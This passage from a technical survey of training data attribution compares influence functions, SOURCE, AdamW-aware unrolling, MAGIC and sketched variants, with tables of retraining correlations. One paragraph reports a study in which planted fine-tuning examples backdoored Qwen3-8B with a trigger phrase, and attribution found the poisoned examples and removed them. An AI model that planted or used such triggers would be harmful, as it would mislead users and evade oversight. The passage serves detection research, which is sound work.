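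They also trained linear and logistic regressions for three epochs, which rules out multiple minima as an explanation. SOURCE again had a higher LDS than influence functions, even with one segment. The gap was large after a few epochs and narrowed with further training, as one would expect if the lack of convergence caused it.

Training in two stages is another problem for influence functions. In one experiment, a network learned digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then digits rotated by 30 degrees. The task was to predict how removing images from the first set would affect queries from the second. Influence functions cannot represent the order of the stages, so Bae and colleagues pooled the two datasets when computing them. SOURCE used one segment per stage and multiplied the effect of the first stage by the fraction of it that survived the second. It scored highest in this experiment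 and in another where a ResNet-50 learned from photographs, cartoons and sketches before training on paintings.

### When the optimizer is AdamW

SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, but most large networks train with AdamW. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient. Leaving aside weight decay and some small corrections, it changes the parameter by

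−η · m/√v

Removing an example from one batch changes the averages m and v as well as the parameter, and both averages carry the change into later steps. With the usual decay rate of 0.9, about 35% of a change in m remains after ten steps. The change in v is harder to follow, because v depends on the square of the gradient and appears in the denominator of the update.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested how ignoring this affects accuracy. Their alternative, AdamW-influence, subtracts the example's gradient at the step that used it, then tracks the derivatives of the parameters, m and v together through the later steps. They measured the true effects by repeating training with the example removed from only that step and everything else unchanged. The table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and true effects at the highest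 and lowest learning rates they tested.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
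| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Modelling the right optimizer raised the correlation in every case. But on MNIST at a learning rate of 0.001, the default for AdamW in common software, even the corrected method was barely useful. The high correlations came from runs with much smaller learning rates.

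Deng and colleagues found that the remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the removal. A larger step takes the parameters further from the point where the linear approximation holds, and the errors of successive steps accumulate. For examples used near the end of the run, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on MNIST. Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the first-order approximation. But the efficient version of SGD-influence that they build on also replaces each batch's Hessian with an average of products of gradients, so some of the error may come from approximating the curvature.

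They also derived an estimate of each score's error that requires no retraining. On the two MNIST networks, this estimate correlated with the true size of the error at 0.83 to 0.89. Users could use it to identify which scores not to trust.

The same trade-off appears when attribution is used to choose training data during a run. Looking more training steps ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. With a fully connected network on MNIST, the best horizon tested was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

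### MAGIC: the exact derivative of one run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative without approximating the curvature or the optimizer. Random choices in training change the model in ways that no attribution method can predict from the data alone, so MAGIC fixes the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice. The trained model is then a deterministic function of the weights on the training examples, and MAGIC differentiates that function.

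The calculation extends the backward pass described above to the optimizer's whole state, which for AdamW includes m and v as well as the parameters. An algorithm called REPLAY stores only a number of states proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, and recomputes the others from the nearest saved state when the backward pass reaches them. Ilyas and Engstrom report that in practice one query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

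Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same random choices. With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, the LDS for a ResNet-9 was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions by training a small set of added parameters, the LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to show them on the same plot.

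These scores measure what one particular model learned from an example, which is narrower than what most earlier tests measured. A data owner who wants to know what the example usually contributes needs an average over many runs. MAGIC can compute that average, but each additional run requires its own training and backward pass.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in the derivative. Otherwise, even an exact derivative at the current data weights can be useless for predicting the effect of removing examples. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that treating the model after a few hundred steps as a fixed starting point was often enough to make the remaining training smooth. The scores then omit the examples' influence during those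 first steps.

### Where the exact derivative stops predicting

How well MAGIC predicts retraining depends heavily on the training procedure. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on data that was half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. They tested whether the models could add and then multiply after training on other sequences of operations, including multiplying and then adding.

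AdamW itself causes trouble because the derivative of √v is 1/(2√v), which grows without limit as v approaches zero. At v = 10⁻¹², it is 500,000. The usual remedy is to replace √v with √(v + c) for a small constant c. With c = 10⁻⁶, the derivative never exceeds 500.

The constant c had to be small but not zero. On a short stretch of training with the 86-million-parameter model, c = 0 gave non-finite scores, while c = 10⁻⁶ gave an LDS of 0.96. With c at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻², the model never learned the arithmetic and solved none of the 200 test problems, while the ordinary model solved 189. A large c probably prevents learning by shrinking the steps. If a parameter's gradients are around 10⁻⁴, v is around 10⁻⁸, and c = 10⁻⁴ makes its steps about a hundred times smaller.

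Even with the right constant, the scores were unusable over a full run of 30,518 steps. The vector in the backward pass grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about 10³⁸, so 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Lee and colleagues then limited the vector's length during the backward pass. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 for two random seeds, and neither was distinguishable from zero with 12 retrainings each.

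Attribution worked over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from a saved checkpoint, continued training for a limited number of steps, and measured the influence of only the data used in those steps. For the smaller model, they removed 1% of the sequences and found the following scores.

| Training steps | Sequences per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
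| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

Batch size also mattered, but the experiments did not fully separate its effect from that of the number of steps. For the larger model, four stretches of 100 steps with 512 sequences each had median scores between 0.86 and 0.99. Gradient similarity at a single checkpoint scored only 0.13 and 0.21 on the two stretches where it was tested. A planned test of SOURCE exceeded a 24-hour limit while still preparing its first segment.

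Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When the random seed, batch size or optimizer changed, the new ranking of the same sequences correlated with the old one at no more than 0.09. Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful sequences. After eight epochs of training without any worked examples, the model solved no problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of data was deleted at random.

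Early stopping violates the assumption behind influence functions, but it makes the unrolled derivative more likely to predict the result of retraining, because a shorter run gives small changes less time to grow. MAGIC's best results on language models come from fine-tuning or short continuations of training, not from training from scratch.

### Many queries from fewer backward passes

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, so 500 queries would take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to share backward passes across queries.

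Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass through training that starts from a weighted sum of query gradients returns the same weighted sum of the queries' scores. The method measures a limited number of these sums, then estimates each query's scores as the closest match it can build from them. Finding the closest match requires one additional pass per measured sum, running forwards through training.

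The best combinations depend on the goal. One algorithm, MAGE, is designed to minimise the total squared error in the scores, so queries with large scores dominate. The other, SPELL, weights every query equally, which suits the LDS because a correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions. The table gives the results for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed.

| Method | Backward passes | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | GPT-2-style model, TinyStories |
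|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Full MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

On CIFAR-10, MAGE with 100 passes recovered the score matrix with a relative error of 16%, compared with 78% for SPELL, yet MAGE had the lower LDS. The total error can be small even when estimates are poor for the many queries whose scores are small.

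SPELL keeps about half of MAGIC's LDS with a fifth of the passes. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff for someone who needs rough rankings for hundreds of queries, but 100 passes still take more computation than 300 training runs. Chen and colleagues compared SPELL with other ways of choosing the combinations, not with EK-FAC or SOURCE, so the experiment doesn't show whether either would do better with the same computation.

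### What replaces the convergence assumption

Unrolling removes the need for a minimum, but each method pays for this in storage or computation.

| Method | Saved from training | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence function | Final parameters | One curvature estimate and one set of training gradients, shared by all queries |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints and the learning rates | The same work at every checkpoint, shared by all queries |
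| SGD-influence | Every parameter vector | One Hessian-vector product per training step, for each query |
| MAGIC | A few optimizer states and the data order | Three to five training runs for each query |

MAGIC is most useful when there are few queries and many training examples to compare. On CIFAR-10, retraining without each of the 50,000 images in turn would take 50,000 runs and answer every query. MAGIC would use that much computation after 10,000 to 17,000 queries. If the question concerns only one group of examples, retraining once without that group takes less computation than one MAGIC backward pass and gives the true effect, including what a first-order estimate misses.

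That first-order error remains even when the derivative is exact. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, MAGIC's LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the training data instead of 1%. For the language model, fine-tuned on 2,048 examples, it stayed above 0.99. How large a change the derivative can predict accurately depends on how smoothly the run responds to changes in its training data. The reliable way to check is to retrain on a few subsets and compare the results with the predictions.

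## Evidence from language models, and noise in the leave-one-out effect

Retraining a large language model even once to check an influence score is usually too expensive. Training also tends to end when the budget for data or computation runs out, so all the problems of early stopping apply. Even with unlimited computation, the effect of removing one document can be much smaller than the change caused by retraining on identical data with a new random seed.

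### How many retrainings it takes to detect one effect

Suppose that removing one document raises the loss on a query by 0.001 on average, and that the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. If we train r models with the document and r without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

0.02 · √(2/r)

With one model of each kind, the standard error is 0.028, or 28 times the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. This requires about 6,270 models of each kind.

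| Design | Effect on the query loss | Models to train |
|---|---|---|
| One document, independent seeds | 0.001 | about 12,500 |
| One document, each pair of runs sharing a seed and differing by 0.002 for other reasons | 0.001 | 64 |
| Twenty documents with similar effects, independent seeds | 0.02 | 32 |

The effect of one example is roughly proportional to 1/n, so with ten times as much training data and the same seed noise, the first design would need a hundred times as many models.

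Noise on this scale also sharply lowers the correlations that researchers use to judge influence functions. If the true effects of different documents have a standard deviation of 0.001, the seeds contribute 400 times as much variance as the choice of document. Even a perfect method's predictions would have a correlation of only 0.05 with effects measured from single retrainings. Averaging 400 retrainings per document would raise the correlation to 0.71, and averaging 1,600 would raise it to 0.89.

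Measuring the noise itself is much easier. *Signal and Noise* (2025) trained ten language models with a billion parameters each, varying the starting parameters and the order of the data, to estimate how much these differences change benchmark scores. Ten runs can roughly estimate the seed noise, but in the example above they would be too few to measure the effect of a single document.

### Fixing the seed, averaging and removing groups

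One response is to fix the seed and the data order, as MAGIC does, and estimate what a document contributed to that run. This suits someone investigating an existing model, but the result depends on arbitrary details of the run, such as when the document appeared. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models change during training, notes that data seen later has a larger influence. It concludes that methods holding the actual run fixed measure something different from methods that model retraining on reshuffled data.

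Averaging over seeds estimates what the document contributes on average. Using each seed for both a run with the document and a run without it estimates the same average with less noise, as long as the two runs stay close together. But small differences can grow quickly during training, and if the runs drift apart, pairing them no longer reduces the noise.

*LoRIF* used this paired design on 1,024 text sequences from WikiText-103. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each omitted one, 2,550 runs in total. They chose the 50 omitted sequences at random before computing any scores, so the test was not limited to examples with large predicted effects. They deleted each sequence from its original batch, which shrank from eight sequences to seven, and left the other batches alone so that one deletion would not change every later batch.

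Removing a group of documents produces a larger effect, which takes fewer models to measure. If 20 documents push the query loss in the same direction, the number of models needed falls by a factor of 400. The effects of 20 random documents partly cancel, so their sum typically grows only with the square root of the group's size, and the number of models falls by a factor of 20. However, a group test can't show which documents mattered, and the first-order approximation tends to be less accurate for large groups.

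### Predicting the whole distribution

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a training run as one random draw from the models that the same data could produce, and try to predict how removing an example changes this distribution. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) already tests the change in the distribution's average, but an example can matter without changing the average. Suppose every run gives a query loss of 0.5 with the example, while without it half the runs give 0.1 and half give 0.9. The average effect is zero, even though removing the example changes the loss by 0.4 in every run.

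The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other, is 0.4 in this case. In a small regression task, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein distance shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. Removing a different example changed the average most.

To estimate such changes without removing the example and retraining, one trains several models on the full data, adds the estimated parameter shift to each, and compares their outputs before and after the shift. The shift differs between models, so it can change the spread of the outputs as well as their average. On handwritten digits, influence functions used this way identified training images whose removal would reduce the variance of the output, and retraining confirmed the predictions.

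Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", so a low correlation with single retrainings is weak evidence against a method. They report that common attribution methods can approximate the distribution of leave-one-out outcomes well. But averaging over many retrainings helps only if the method predicts the average effect correctly. Averaging can't correct the wrong response that influence functions predict in flat directions when training stopped early.

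The same paper proves that if stochastic gradient descent settles at a local minimum, the derivative from unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function plus a component in directions of exactly zero curvature. The minimum does not have to be unique. The proof requires step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, nonzero curvatures that are bounded away from zero, and an example whose gradient has no component in the flat directions at the minimum. In an experiment on concrete-strength data, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the zero-curvature component hardly affected the predictions.

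This largely answers the objection that networks have many minima, but not the objection about early stopping, because the agreement appears only after long training. A second proof in the paper assumes that the final parameters are random draws concentrated where the training loss is lowest. There is no reason to expect this assumption to hold for a language model stopped after one pass through its data.

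### Different definitions of influence give different rankings

The seed is only one of the choices that define a leave-one-out effect. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists three: the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the training example, and the training process that turns this change into a new model. The paper calls the combination a counterfactual specification. Two methods with different specifications can disagree even if each is exactly right for its own specification.

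To separate such disagreement from approximation errors, they trained logistic regression on images of clothing until the gradient was very close to zero. They then changed one choice at a time and compared the rankings of 1,000 training examples. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. The table also gives results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. A logit is the score a network gives a class before converting scores to probabilities. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit.

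| Rankings compared | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the query loss and on the margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Effect on the query loss and on the logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Removing the example and adding a weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| One training step and five training steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| One training step and full re-optimisation, by inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

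The last row matters most for early stopping. Gradient similarity estimates the effect of one more step on an example, while an influence function estimates the effect of re-optimising completely. The rankings they produce are almost unrelated even on a converged convex model. A model that stopped early lies somewhere between these two cases, so neither ranking can safely replace one obtained by repeating its training.

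For the convolutional network, removing an example and increasing its weight had effects of opposite sign, as expected, for only 11% of examples, far below the 50% expected by chance. A leftover gradient could explain this, because further training would have the same effect in both cases and could outweigh the example's own effect.

The choice of behaviour also affects practical results. Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked the images by how much each one appeared to harm predictions on a clean set. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.2.

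| Method | Loss | Logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| Influence function with the stochastic Neumann series | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

Influence functions appear much better than TracIn if we measure only the loss, but much worse if we measure only the logit.

In a test on the language model Qwen3-8B, 500 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. TracIn scored 0.872 at finding these examples when it measured the logit of the wrong answer, but 0.481 when it measured the loss on the whole response, most of which was an explanation. Removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest by the logit cut the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% that resulted from removing all the planted examples. Group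 removal works well as a test here because its effect is large enough to distinguish clearly from seed noise.

In an earlier paper, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, three of these researchers attributed poor results partly to the weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. The newer experiments suggest a related cause, which is that the loss on a query may be a poor measure of the behaviour in question. If so, a more accurate inverse Hessian would not help.

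### Language models trained without a construction or a fact

In a controlled test at the scale of pretraining, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one language model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then checked whether high-scoring sentences had the property. The largest models had 356 million parameters. One corpus had 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and the other had 4.8 billion from Wikipedia. They trained each model for one pass through its data.

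The grammatical properties were quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars"), words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative, questions such as "Which girls ran?", and reflexives such as "himself". Each query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one. The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. For the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the last three columns show the share of the top ten sentences that had the property.

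| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words that need a negative | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which" questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC's success rate varied from 30% to 86%, but many of the other sentences it ranked highly were plausibly relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help the model learn which pronoun to use.

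Facts were harder. Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and used only those whose entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. Even with TrackStar, the best method, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities for Common Corpus, and at most 26% did for Wikipedia. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 22% had no finite verb (for example, a place name followed by a date). They attribute this to rescaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

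Filtering had a surprisingly small effect on factual recall. The full Wikipedia model got 659 of the 3,221 tested facts right, and the filtered model still got 398 of these right after every matching sentence that mentioned both entities was removed. The filtered model also got 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering made other questions easier by removing some competing answers.

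The filtered model may also have lost some of the 261 facts by chance, because the two models saw their data in different orders and the study used one seed per setting. Those facts may not have depended on the removed sentences, in which case we should not expect any attribution method to find those sentences. Training a second model on the full corpus in a new order would show how many answers change by chance.

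### Finding relevant text is not predicting a removal

Two earlier studies cited by Sindlinger and colleagues also found that influence methods often miss the text that states a fact. Ruis and colleagues tested EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and it placed fact-supporting documents among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar was worse at finding such text than BM25, a search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

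In the researchers' own experiment, BM25 found reflexives perfectly, compared with 30% for K-FAC. This is unsurprising, because the query contains a word such as "himself" and the researchers defined the property by the presence of such words. For facts, BM25 did worse than the best influence method when it ranked sentences by the difference between two answers, because only the names of the answers differ. It did much better when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

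BM25 never uses the model, so it ranks documents the same way whether or not the model learned anything from them. It is good at finding documents about Warsaw, but its ranking is not evidence that removing one would change the model's answer about Warsaw. If a thousand documents state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, all of them are relevant, but removing any one will probably change nothing. A document that never states this fact may still affect the answer by teaching the model that Warsaw is a city where governments meet.

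A retrieval score therefore does not show how well an influence function predicts the effect of removing training examples. The filtered models in Sindlinger and colleagues' study come closer to a removal test, because they show that the removed sentences mattered together, though not how much any one sentence mattered. The researchers' scores could not have predicted the size of each sentence's effect, because they discard the length of each gradient.

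### When removing one example changes almost nothing

Redundancy can make the leave-one-out effect shrink as a dataset grows. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. For each generated image, they recorded the largest change that leaving any one unit out of the training data would cause, with the prompt and the random noise used for generation held fixed. A unit was a single image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist.

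Retraining for every unit would have been impossible, so they built each generator from several separately trained models and averaged their outputs. They used each unit to train a different combination of the models, so switching those models off removes the unit's influence completely. For example, four models with two per image give six combinations, enough for six images. When any one image is removed, each of the others has still been used to train at least one of the two remaining models. With twenty models and ten per image, there are 184,756 combinations.

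Across 24 such generators, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven datasets, the average largest change fell as the training set grew. The decline roughly followed a power law, which explained 85% of the variation when the researchers compared pixels and 59% when they compared the images' content. The change also declined when they removed all the images of one person or by one artist, and when they divided each dataset into 96 units so that each removal took out the same proportion of the data regardless of the dataset's size. The smaller weight of each example in a larger dataset is therefore not the only cause of the decline.

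Switching off several models changes the output even if the missing image had no effect, which is a weakness of the method. Models trained on more data may agree more closely with one another, which would reduce this unrelated change and could account for part of the decline. The direct check retrained ordinary diffusion models without each image in turn and also found a decline, for both handwritten digits and images of clothing. But such retraining is practical only at a small scale, since even training sets of 256 and 1,024 digits together required 1,282 models.

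Dai and Gifford suggest that large datasets repeat the same information many times, and they expect the effect in other kinds of model for that reason. They did not test language models. If their explanation applies to language models too, most individual documents in a pretraining corpus have leave-one-out effects near zero, and ranking the documents mostly sorts them by differences too small to matter. There are exceptions even in very large datasets. Earlier research found that image generators trained on around a billion images still produce near-copies of training images, at a rate of about one in a million.
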